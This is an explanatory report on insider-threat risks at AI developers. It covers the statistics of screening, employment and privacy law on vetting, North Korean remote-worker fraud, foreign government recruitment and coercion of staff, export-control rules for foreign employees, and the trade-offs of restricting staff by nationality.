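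More than 98 percent of the people flagged have done nothing wrong, because innocent employees far outnumber guilty ones. Statisticians call the proportion of guilty people in a group the base rate, and here it is one in a thousand. Even if the test caught all five insiders, only 2 percent of the people it flagged would be guilty. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than one innocent person in 1,100.

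Nobody knows what share of an AI company's employees are malicious. If 50 of the 5,000 employees were, about 15 percent of those flagged by the hypothetical test would be guilty, still far too few to justify dismissing anyone. Martin and Mercer report that practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable predictors of insider risk. Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) are associated with only a slightly higher risk.

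The polygraph is the best-known attempt to identify insider threats with a test. It records physical responses such as heart rate while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates the results for a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The agency could set the test strictly enough to catch most of the spies or leniently enough to accuse few innocent people.

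| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Share of those failing who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

Both results are optimistic, because the council assumed an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and expected real screening to do worse. It based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of questions about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. A question like "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but screening relies on broader questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, and an honest employee may not be sure what counts. Truthful people can also react strongly because they are anxious, or because they belong to a stigmatized group and expect not to be believed. A trained spy may be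 able to control these reactions.

Failing the same test is much stronger evidence of guilt in a criminal investigation. If half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the setting. The National Research Council found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms per guilty person far more than the test's accuracy did. It also noted that the same arithmetic applies to any method of similar accuracy. That would include personality questionnaires and software that scores employees for risk.

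A second test would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Running another test with the same error rates on the 254 flagged employees would then leave about four malicious insiders and 12 innocent people, so roughly a quarter would be malicious. In practice, the errors would probably overlap. If the first test flagged someone for working odd hours during a divorce, the second might well flag them too. The council found no serious research on combining screening methods in this way.

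It concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees. The tests might still deter people or prompt confessions, but an agency that used them should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against the employee.

### What weak signs are good for

Even so, a sign that is too weak to show that a particular employee is malicious can still be useful. In the example, a flagged employee is about 18 times as likely to be malicious as an employee picked at random. A security team that cannot closely study the activity of 5,000 people may be able to do so for 254, and it would expect that group to include four or five of the insiders. Shaw and Sellers similarly propose that investigators use the critical path to set priorities among employees who have already come to their attention.

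This works only if the closer look is discreet, does little harm to an innocent person and can clear them. A quick check of whether someone's downloads fit their current project meets those conditions, but a hostile interview does not. If the company suspends all 254 people, it creates about 250 new grievances. According to Shaw and Sellers, grievances and clumsy responses move people closer to acting, so a badly used test could create more insiders than it catches.

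Support is easier to justify because it is worth giving even to people who would never do any harm. An employee who is drinking heavily or grieving may need time off or counseling, and a manager can offer either without suspecting them of anything. Keeping this help separate from security investigations matters because people will avoid it if they think asking for it puts them on a list.

Specific acts deserve a stronger response than traits do. Few people upload confidential designs to a personal account, so those who do are much more likely to be wrongdoers than people who are lonely, in debt or born abroad. A company can reasonably suspend someone's access while it investigates an upload, but it should dismiss them for theft only if it finds evidence of theft. No test is likely to identify an insider who shows no signs and has not yet done anything unusual, so the company also has to limit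 the damage that any one employee could do.

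## How far can an AI company check people before hiring them?

Before hiring someone, an employer can verify their identity and work history and check for a relevant criminal record. Hidden ties to a foreign government are much harder to find, and in the United States the best tools for finding them belong to the government. Nobody can reliably predict which applicants will later steal.

### Ordinary checks and government clearances

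American technology companies usually pay an outside firm to screen the people they want to hire. These checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research. Such checks can expose an invented job or a fraud conviction, but they can also miss convictions because American criminal records are scattered among thousands of local courts. They have almost no chance of revealing that an applicant is in regular contact with a foreign intelligence officer, since no commercial database records that.

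A government security clearance involves a much deeper investigation. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, and give fingerprints, and some take a polygraph test. Investigators examine applicants' finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and interview them and people who know them. Lying on the form is a federal crime, whereas an applicant who lies to a private employer usually loses only the job. After granting a clearance, the government continues to search criminal, financial and other records automatically, a process it calls continuous vetting, so that it can learn of an arrest or a sudden large debt between formal reviews.

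A company cannot grant its own staff security clearances. As RAND explains, to get a clearance a person must need classified information for official duties and have a US government agency as a sponsor. Model weights aren't classified just because they are valuable and kept secret. The company also needs a sponsor for its own facility clearance, the government's permission for an organization to handle classified work. An AI developer with a classified defense contract can therefore obtain clearances for the people working on that contract, but not for everyone who trains its commercial models.

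Clearances also fail. Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all had one.

### Proposals for AI developers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims for vetting as close to a security clearance as a private company can get. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on the job's access to the most capable models and critical systems. US agencies similarly base the depth of vetting on how much damage someone in the position could do, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*.

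| Sensitivity level | Vetting | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A "Private SF-86" disclosure form | Standard confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| 3 | The same form | Also reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | The form, plus interviews with the person and their references | Also notifying the company of travel |
| 5, for people who look after model weights | The form and interviews | Also special rules for handling weights; restrictions after leaving |

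The company would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It would also rescreen them after a warning sign or a move to a more sensitive job.

Requiring the form at every level seems excessive. The lowest level is for ordinary corporate access, and even a recruiter or an accountant would have to give the company a detailed account of their private life, which it would then have to protect. The company also often couldn't verify the answers. A government investigator can check an applicant's account of their foreign contacts against intelligence files, but a private screening firm is limited to sources it can lawfully search.

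Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, or whether developers will need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws. They also don't settle how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

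Gekker and colleagues propose two ways for the government to help. It could extend the clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive jobs, or it could run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. The second option looks better for most staff because it would fill the largest gap in private vetting without a full investigation of every researcher. It would still need rules on which companies qualify, what the agency may tell an employer, and how an applicant can challenge a mistake. The agenda leaves these details open, along with how the government would enforce such requirements and protect companies' trade secrets. Its participants ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not put them among their ten most important priorities.

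### What the law allows

A US employer can check a good deal about an applicant if it asks permission and waits until the right stage. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers most background reports that employers buy from outside firms, including reports that have nothing to do with credit. It requires the employer to:

1. Tell the applicant in a separate written document that it may obtain a report.
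2. Get the applicant's written permission.
3. Send the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before rejecting them because of it.
4. Send a final notice after the rejection, naming the screening firm and explaining how to dispute errors.

The third step matters because screening firms sometimes attach one person's conviction to someone else with the same name.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act sets stricter rules for reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. Employers must explain what the report will cover, get written permission and offer a copy. Screening firms generally cannot report convictions more than seven years old. The permission rule also applies to later reports on existing staff, unless the employer suspects misconduct, so a form signed on the first day may not cover years of rescreening.

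California's Fair Chance Act prevents most employers from asking about convictions until they have made a conditional offer. An employer that wants to withdraw the offer must consider how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves, then give the applicant at least five business days to respond. A recent conviction for selling an employer's files would be a good reason to reject someone who would handle model weights, but a four-year-old conviction for drunk driving probably would not be.

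The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from requiring or even suggesting that applicants take a lie detector test. A narrow exception covers investigations of a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, when the employer reasonably suspects an employee who had access. The government may also test some employees of its national security contractors.

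The table shows how these and other employment laws apply to a developer in California.

| Subject | What the employer may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions | Check after a conditional offer, with written permission if it buys a report | Ask earlier, or consider arrests that ended without a conviction |
| Credit history | Check with written permission for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets | Check for most other jobs |
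| Character and reputation | Hire a firm to interview people who know the applicant, after giving notice and getting written permission | Commission the report secretly |
| Mental health | Ask after an offer, if the question is relevant to the job and everyone entering that job has to answer it | Ask before an offer |
| Social media | Read public posts | Ask an applicant for passwords or access to private accounts |
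| Lie detection | Nothing, for an ordinary applicant | Require or suggest a test |

A company writing a "Private SF-86" would therefore have to remove some of the government's questions and ask others only after making an offer. Asking about foreign relatives would also risk illegal discrimination by national origin.

In the European Union, employers may process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it. The rules vary by country, and an applicant's consent is usually not enough, partly because someone who needs a job may not feel free to refuse. In England and Wales, an employer can obtain a basic check with the applicant's consent, but it shows only "unspent" convictions, which the law still expects people to disclose. More detailed checks are limited to specified work, such as jobs with children, and would not normally be available for an AI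 research job. It is also a crime in the UK for an employer to make applicants request their own police records and hand them over. A developer with offices in San Francisco, London and Paris therefore cannot check everyone in the same way, even if they will have the same access.

### North Korea's remote workers

Deep vetting does little good if the person doing the job is not the person the company vetted. North Korea has exploited this by placing workers in remote technology jobs under false identities, mainly to earn money for its government and weapons programs. The US Treasury estimates that these schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*.

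The worker usually uses a real American's identity, so an ordinary background check may come back clean because the record belongs to that person. *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that conspirators in one scheme allegedly used background-check firms to choose whose identities to steal. Staffing agencies can make the problem worse by assuring employers that they have already checked a worker.

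Impostors use software to change their faces in video interviews, and their associates supply references, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Worker Scams Swamp Remote Hires* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reported in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* that the security company Nisos infiltrated one group that used AI in its interviews. Sometimes an accomplice attends the interview in the applicant's place.

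The company then sends a laptop to an American address. A paid accomplice there, known as a facilitator, connects it to a home internet line and lets the worker control it from abroad. A house with many such computers is called a laptop farm. Some facilitators install remote-access software, which the employer may be able to detect. Others attach a device that passes along the keyboard, screen and mouse signals, so the activity appears to come from inside the United States.

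An impostor may also do the job well, so good performance reviews don't show that an employee is genuine. James Collier of Google's threat intelligence group told the Financial Times that one client, on learning about a fake worker, replied that "he's one of our best employees".

In April 2026 a federal court in Boston sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to more than seven. Their scheme used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 US companies and earned over $5 million, according to Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026). In October the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people over another scheme, two of whom it had arrested. Prosecutors say this scheme earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2025 (Greig, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop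 farms responsible for $3 million*, 2026). Agents had raided more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas in September, but the department did not say whether those were connected to the charges.

Together, the two schemes earned about $8 million over several years, or roughly 1 percent of the Treasury's estimate for 2024 alone. Prosecutors evidently still can't reach most of the business. Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that the security company CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026.

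The schemes brought in only about $40,000 to $50,000 per company, so many of the jobs were probably short or part-time. A worker can still do serious damage in a short time. In the Wang case, someone overseas spent several weeks in early 2024 looking through a defense contractor's systems and obtained export-controlled technical data. The Justice Department said in an earlier announcement that North Korean workers at an Atlanta blockchain company stole more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency.

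Prosecutors have not publicly identified a leading AI developer as a victim of these schemes, but this is weak reassurance because they rarely name the companies involved. One earlier case affected 300 companies, including an unnamed "premier" technology company in Silicon Valley. In July 2026, an FBI official said the bureau had just found a North Korean working remotely for a US federal agency, according to Federal News Network's *FBI investigating North Korean remote IT staffer working for US agency* (2026).

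### Checks that catch an impostor

The most useful checks test whether the applicant is the person they claim to be. In its July 2025 guidance, the FBI recommends in-person fingerprinting or drug tests where possible. It also tells companies to contact previous employers and universities directly, rather than through details the applicant supplies, and to keep images from interviews to compare with the person who appears at later meetings. It advises sending a laptop only to the address on the person's identity document, unless the person can prove another address, and giving no access until the background check is complete. Payroll staff can look for several employees using the same bank details.

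When an interview has to be remote, the FBI suggests asking applicants to point the camera out of the window and answer questions about where they are. Interviewers can also ask them to wave a hand in front of their face, which may disrupt an AI-generated image, though this test will probably become less useful as the software improves. 조's *새 직원, 알고 보니 해커"...FBI, 북한 등 '위장 취업' 경보* (in Korean) reports that North Korean hackers have also secretly recorded webcam video of more than 900 technology workers, which is another reason not to trust an applicant's face on video.

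Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) relays advice from the security consultancy Unit 42 that no single control is enough. But an AI developer with offices can avoid much of the problem by having new employees collect their laptops in person. Someone who interviewed them should be there to check that they match both their identity document and the person in the interview. A hired stand-in might get through the first day, but would struggle to keep coming to the office and discussing work that someone else was doing. The company should apply the same checks to every new employee, since an impostor may well be using an American's name.

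### What screening is worth

Gekker and colleagues cite the Google engineer Linwei Ding as evidence that conventional background checks may be insufficient. His case better supports continued checks after hiring, because he had worked at Google for more than two years before his first known upload. Even a clearance investigation when he joined might have found nothing relevant. A later review that asked about outside jobs could have revealed his Chinese ventures, but only if he answered honestly or Google could check his answers.

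Klaus Fuchs is a better example of what deeper vetting before hiring could achieve. A private employer would probably not have discovered his communist past, but a government check could have. His case strongly supports the limited intelligence checks that Gekker and colleagues propose, provided the agency passes on what it knows.

Even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from foreign agents, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which proposes what developers should disclose about their safety precautions. It treats a low number of flagged employees as reassuring if the vetting is thorough. That condition matters because a company that barely checks people will also flag few of them.

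An AI developer should verify the identity and work history of everyone it hires, since this is cheap and intrudes little on honest applicants. Interviews and questions about finances make more sense for the small group who can copy or change the model weights. Extending them to the whole company would flag many people who have debts or family abroad but no intention of stealing anything.

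## What can be done about foreign governments that press or recruit staff?

A foreign government may approach an employee who passed every check on joining. Some governments recruit staff with money, prestige or an appeal to patriotism, and some coerce them through their relatives or passports. The difference affects what an employer can do, because a coerced employee is a victim who may come forward if it seems safe, while a recruited one has something to hide.

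### How recruiters approach engineers

Recruitment is better documented than pressure, because some cases have ended in court. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer in China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a Chinese-born engineer at the jet-engine maker GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. The hosts paid the engineer's expenses and a fee, and Xu later asked him for technical details. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he traveled to Belgium to meet the engineer, and an American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. Xu had also directed Ji Chaoqun, a student in Chicago who collected background information on engineers and scientists the ministry might recruit.

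Universities invite engineers to speak all the time, so nothing about the first step would have looked improper.

China's talent programs recruit openly, offering researchers abroad money, laboratories or startup funding to work in China, sometimes part-time. Thousand Talents is the best known. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* names Qiming as a program through which Beijing now recruits, and adds that China has also pursued leading researchers with no ties to the country. Many governments try to attract scientists, and an American company's employee does not generally commit a crime by applying. Applying becomes a problem when someone hides a second job or offers an employer's secrets to win a place. Xiaorong You, a chemist and naturalized US citizen, sought Thousand Talents funding for a business based on drink-can coating formulas she had stolen from American employers, and a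 jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021. Linwei Ding wrote in his application to a talent program that his startup would help China match the international level in computing infrastructure.

AI companies also expect more personal approaches. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in October 2026 describes OpenAI training sessions in which staff hear about a stranger who befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work, and about agents who use sex or romance. These are teaching scenarios that show what the company fears, and they aren't evidence that its staff have been approached in these ways.

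### What is known about coercion

In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China. The plotters had flown his elderly father to the United States to deliver the message. Chinese authorities have also detained relatives of Uyghur journalists who work in Washington. These cases prove that the Chinese government will use families to reach people in the United States, but its targets were a fugitive and reporters it regarded as hostile. The claim that it would also use an AI engineer's parents to obtain a training method is an inference from these cases.

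The evidence about researchers themselves is milder. Students on Chinese government scholarships sign contracts naming guarantors, often relatives, who must repay the money if the student breaks the terms. This gives officials financial leverage over the family, though the contracts are usually meant to make graduates return home.

Since early 2026 China has also required certain AI founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval to go abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Some state-owned companies already held senior executives' passports. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need approval,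 even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, who did not know how many people the limits cover.

New Chinese border rules took effect on September 15. Chinese citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security may be barred from leaving China for six months to three years after they return, according to the Associated Press report *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (ABC News, 2026). Officials can also stop people from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial security. China's internet regulator says ordinary travelers have nothing to worry about.

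All these limits are meant to stop knowledge from leaving China, and they are not known to have helped anyone extract secrets from an American company. But a Chinese engineer in San Francisco who wants to visit a sick parent now has to consider whether officials could stop them from returning to the US. An official who wanted a favor could exploit that worry without making a threat.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The law doesn't exempt citizens living abroad or specify how the duty applies to them, and legal scholars disagree about how far it reaches. The wording probably matters less than the leverage the government has over a particular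 person. Someone with parents in Shanghai may not feel able to refuse a request that someone whose whole family lives in Canada can ignore, although the law applies to both.

| Form of pressure | Evidence about researchers and engineers | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Money, flattery and paid trips | Convictions of recruiters and of people who sold secrets | How common it is at AI companies |
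| Talent programs | Openly advertised; some applicants stole secrets | That applying is itself a sign of theft |
| Appeals to patriotism | Appear in applications such as Ding's | How often they persuade anyone |
| Passports and exit bans | China's limits on its own AI staff | That officials would use them against staff of US companies |
| Threats to relatives | Guarantor contracts; travel approval for families | Direct threats, which are documented against dissidents and fugitives |

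Herbig found that coercion was nobody's main motive after 1979, which suggests that it is rare among Americans who spy. But her list leaves out foreign citizens who were not tried as American offenders, and anyone who quietly gave in or refused.

### How many people this concerns

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security. AI companies do not publish their own figures.

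The most quoted newer figures come from MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked authors at major AI conferences, but accounts of them differ. Just Security reports that 38 percent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and similar conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, in Romanian, gives 38 percent as the Chinese share of top AI specialists working in the United States, up from 27 percent three years before, and 37 percent as the American share, up from 31 percent. MacroPolo sorted people by where they went to college, so its Chinese group includes some who have since become US citizens. The figures also don't describe the staff of any one company.

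A rule against Chinese nationals would affect a large part of the field. A group that large could well include some spies. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, estimated a 90 percent chance that China already has spies at both companies. Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Coxon may be right that there are spies, but his estimate doesn't help a security team decide whom to suspect.

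### How the deemed-export rule works

US export law can restrict what a company shows a foreign employee, even in its own US offices. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the rule by saying that working side by side is the most effective way to pass on technical know-how.

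According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), a release can happen when someone inspects an item that reveals the technology, or through a conversation or written message. A design review can therefore be an export. The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the machine-readable version.

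A company needs a license only if all of the following are true:

1. The technology or source code is subject to the export regulations and is not exempt, as published material and fundamental research generally are.
2. The recipient is a foreign person under the rule.
3. Sending the same material to that person's country would require a license.
4. No license exception applies.

The relevant country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, regardless of birthplace. The table shows the results, based largely on examples in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*.

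| Employee working in the United States | Country whose export rules apply |
|---|---|
| Indian citizen with no other status | India |
| Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of the UK | UK |
| Indian citizen who later also became a UK citizen | UK |
| Indian citizen with a US green card | None; the rule does not apply |
| Refugee or asylum holder with protected status | None; the rule does not apply |
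| Naturalized US citizen | None; the rule does not apply |

The State Department's separate rules for military technology are stricter because they count every citizenship a person holds or has held. Under those rules, the department's policy is to refuse all licenses for Chinese nationals.

Each BIS application covers one person. The employer submits the person's passport, visa, résumé and work permit, and explains what technology the person will see and why. The résumé has to cover education, past jobs, research and military service, and explain any gaps. The employer must also submit a plan for keeping the technology away from people without permission to see it, called a technology control plan. BIS approves the application if the employer accepts its conditions and BIS finds no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach the wrong users. The employee then signs a promise not to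 pass the technology on, and the employer reports every year on the employee's visa and job. The employer no longer needs the license if the employee gets a green card.

That exemption would have covered Abdulrahman Alfozan, a permanent resident, so OpenAI could have shown him controlled technology without a license. Sending such material to Saudi Arabia would have been an ordinary export, but the rule gave OpenAI no reason to look at him more closely beforehand.

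The rule also covers different secrets than those an AI company most wants to keep. A design for an advanced chip may be on the government's control list, while an extremely valuable new way of training a language model may not be. The overlap is growing, though. Just Security points out that a model's output can be controlled technology. For example, an employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might receive an answer that only a licensed person may see.

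### Model weights and the June 2026 letter

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the control, which applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Companies needed a license to send these weights to any country. The government would normally approve exports to close allies and refuse the rest.

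The control was aimed more at weights leaving the country than at foreign staff in American offices. Two law firm guides to the rule, ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, both describe an exemption for deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States.

Companies had 120 days to comply. On May 13, 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. More than a year later, the law firm Mayer Brown still described the government's position as "a non-enforcement policy" in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq.

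The government then went further than the withdrawn rule. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

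Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to the company's most advanced models, even though the government was apparently worried about a way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, not about insiders. On June 26 Lutnick exempted them from the order for Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later the department lifted the remaining controls (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

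That settled the matter only for those two models. The ordinary deemed-export rule still applies to technology on the control list, but there is still no published standard for when a foreign employee needs a license to use an unreleased model. Mayer Brown considers the letter's legal basis novel. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. A company planning its staffing therefore has to allow for the possibility of another letter. Just Security reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models altogether.

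### When export compliance becomes discrimination

Federal law limits how far an employer can treat people differently because of their citizenship or national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to discriminate against US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents by citizenship status in recruitment, hiring and firing. People on temporary work visas lack that protection, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects them too from discrimination by national origin. An employer may treat people differently when a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

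Export rules give employers much less reason to turn away foreign nationals than some assume. The rules restrict the release of particular technology to particular people, but the Bureau of Industry and Security advises that they do not prohibit or regulate the hiring of foreign nationals. A company that advertises a job for "US citizens only" because of export controls would exclude permanent residents and refugees to whom it could show everything without a license.

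In 2023, for example, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties after the Justice Department found that it had required newly hired permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport. The company had combined its export checks with its checks on people's right to work. Permanent residents need no export license, and some have no valid foreign passport. The department recommended keeping the two processes separate.

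An AI company can limit questions about citizenship and residency to staff who will handle controlled technology, explain why it is asking, and keep the answers away from hiring managers. Requiring everyone with a Chinese-sounding name to prove their status would be unlawful and useless.

### The case for limits by nationality

Some US officials and politicians want broader limits. Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security vulnerability, according to Mint. In January 2026, eleven senators asked the Energy Department to ban Chinese citizens from its national laboratories. About 3,200 Chinese nationals were approved to work there in fiscal year 2024, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. The senators argue that Chinese law obliges all citizens to help its intelligence services,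 that Beijing intimidates people abroad, and that the department cannot properly vet so many people.

Even an honest person can be vulnerable to pressure, because a government has powers over its own citizens that it lacks over anyone else. It can cancel a passport or stop someone at the airport. The argument therefore does not depend on Chinese scientists being disloyal. Vetting is also poor at uncovering this kind of pressure.

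But citizenship is only a rough guide to that vulnerability. A nationality test would clear a naturalized American who is exposed through parents in Beijing, and exclude a Chinese citizen whose close family all live in California. Governments can also recruit people with money, which requires no family connection. A ban on Chinese nationals would have left Tai Shen Kuo's two American sources in their Pentagon jobs.

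The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, calls excluding people by nationality "strategic self-harm" that pushes researchers elsewhere and speeds up China's own development. It proposes openness by default, with tighter controls in defined sensitive areas. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a scientist refused a research grant for security reasons keeps the idea, learns that it may be valuable, and has more reason to take it to a foreign government. An engineer suddenly shut out of a company's main project would be in much the same position, though the argument doesn't show how many people act on this incentive.

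The last objection is that employees who expect suspicion will hide that they are being pressured. If colleagues of the same nationality have already lost access, someone who receives a worrying call from home may think it safer not to tell the security team, and the company then loses its best chance of learning about the approach.

### What the China Initiative showed

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, offers a partial test. It officially aimed to counter economic espionage and other threats from the Chinese government. It prosecuted people rather than banning anyone's employment, but critics said it led investigators to treat ties with China as suspicious in themselves.

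In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* built a database of 77 cases from the US Justice Department's China Initiative. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of the cases involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers trade-secret theft as well as spying for governments. Many of the cases against academics concerned failures to disclose Chinese funding or positions, and several of those failed. Prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after an FBI agent admitted using false information about him.

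The Justice Department credited its China Initiative with the cases against Xu and You, and one of the initiative's best-known convictions was of Charles Lieber, an American-born Harvard chemist who had lied about his part in Thousand Talents. C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) is therefore too sweeping about the initiative as a whole when it says prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. Investigators did best when they had evidence of a specific theft, approach or lie. When they relied on ties to China alone, they pursued some people who had done nothing criminal, and a nationality test would have missed both You and Lieber.

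Studies of scientists' behavior mostly support the warning about talent. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-origin academics in the United States in the winter of 2021–22. About 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers there, and 61 percent had thought about leaving. The team also found in publication records that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by about 75 percent after the initiative began. The initiative cannot account for the whole increase, because the pandemic and growth in China's research budgets overlapped with it. Academics worried about their treatment may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

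Robert Flynn and fellow economists found smaller effects when they compared the careers of Chinese students with those of other students. Between 2016 and 2019, Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programs, and those who did became 4 percent less likely to stay afterward. Established AI researchers seem even less likely to leave. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025.

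An American company should therefore not expect most of its Chinese staff to leave if the political climate gets worse. It is more likely to lose future recruits, who are harder to count. A direct ban on access would be much harsher than the initiative, so these studies may understate the effects of a ban. The initiative's supporters would most need to show that it deterred theft, but no study has measured this.

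The claim about reporting is the hardest to test. Frightened academics might well avoid the authorities, but the survey did not measure how many had concealed an approach. A company stands to lose the help of employees who are afraid to come forward. In the GE Aviation case, the FBI caught Xu because an engineer with roots in China agreed to help after agents questioned him. He might have been less willing if he had expected them to treat him as a spy whatever he did.

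### Measures that apply to everyone

A company can reduce the danger without singling out staff by nationality, and it can start by helping people who are under pressure. Every employee should know one person to contact, outside their own chain of managers, if someone threatens them or their family. That person should be able to arrange an independent lawyer, immigration advice and an introduction to the FBI. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports that the FBI's regional offices brief AI developers on insider threats.

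A company has to be honest about what it can promise employees who report pressure from a foreign government. It can't protect an employee's family in another country, and it cannot guarantee secrecy if the employee has already handed over files or a court demands records. It can promise that no one will lose their job, pay or visa sponsorship just for reporting a threat. It may still need to move the person off sensitive work for a while, since the threat is real whether or not they intend to give in. Employees will find that easier to accept if the company has told everyone in advance that this may happen and lets them return when the danger has passed.

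Travel briefings should depend on the trip and on what the traveler knows. An American-born researcher with access to model weights needs one before a conference in Dubai as much as a Chinese colleague does before visiting family. Both should take a clean laptop with no stored secrets, and neither should be able to reach the weights from abroad. The briefing should cover what to do if border officials take a device, whom to call if they keep a passport, and how to handle a generous speaking invitation. It should be short, since staff who visit family every year will hear it repeatedly. A brief conversation after the trip makes it easier for travelers to mention an odd question or a new friend.

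Rules on outside work should also apply to all staff. Asking everyone in a sensitive job to declare second jobs, startups, foreign government funding and applications to talent programs would cover Chinese, Saudi, French and American offers. An employee can lie, as Ding did about his plans, but a false answer gives the company a clear reason to act that is unrelated to the person's ancestry.

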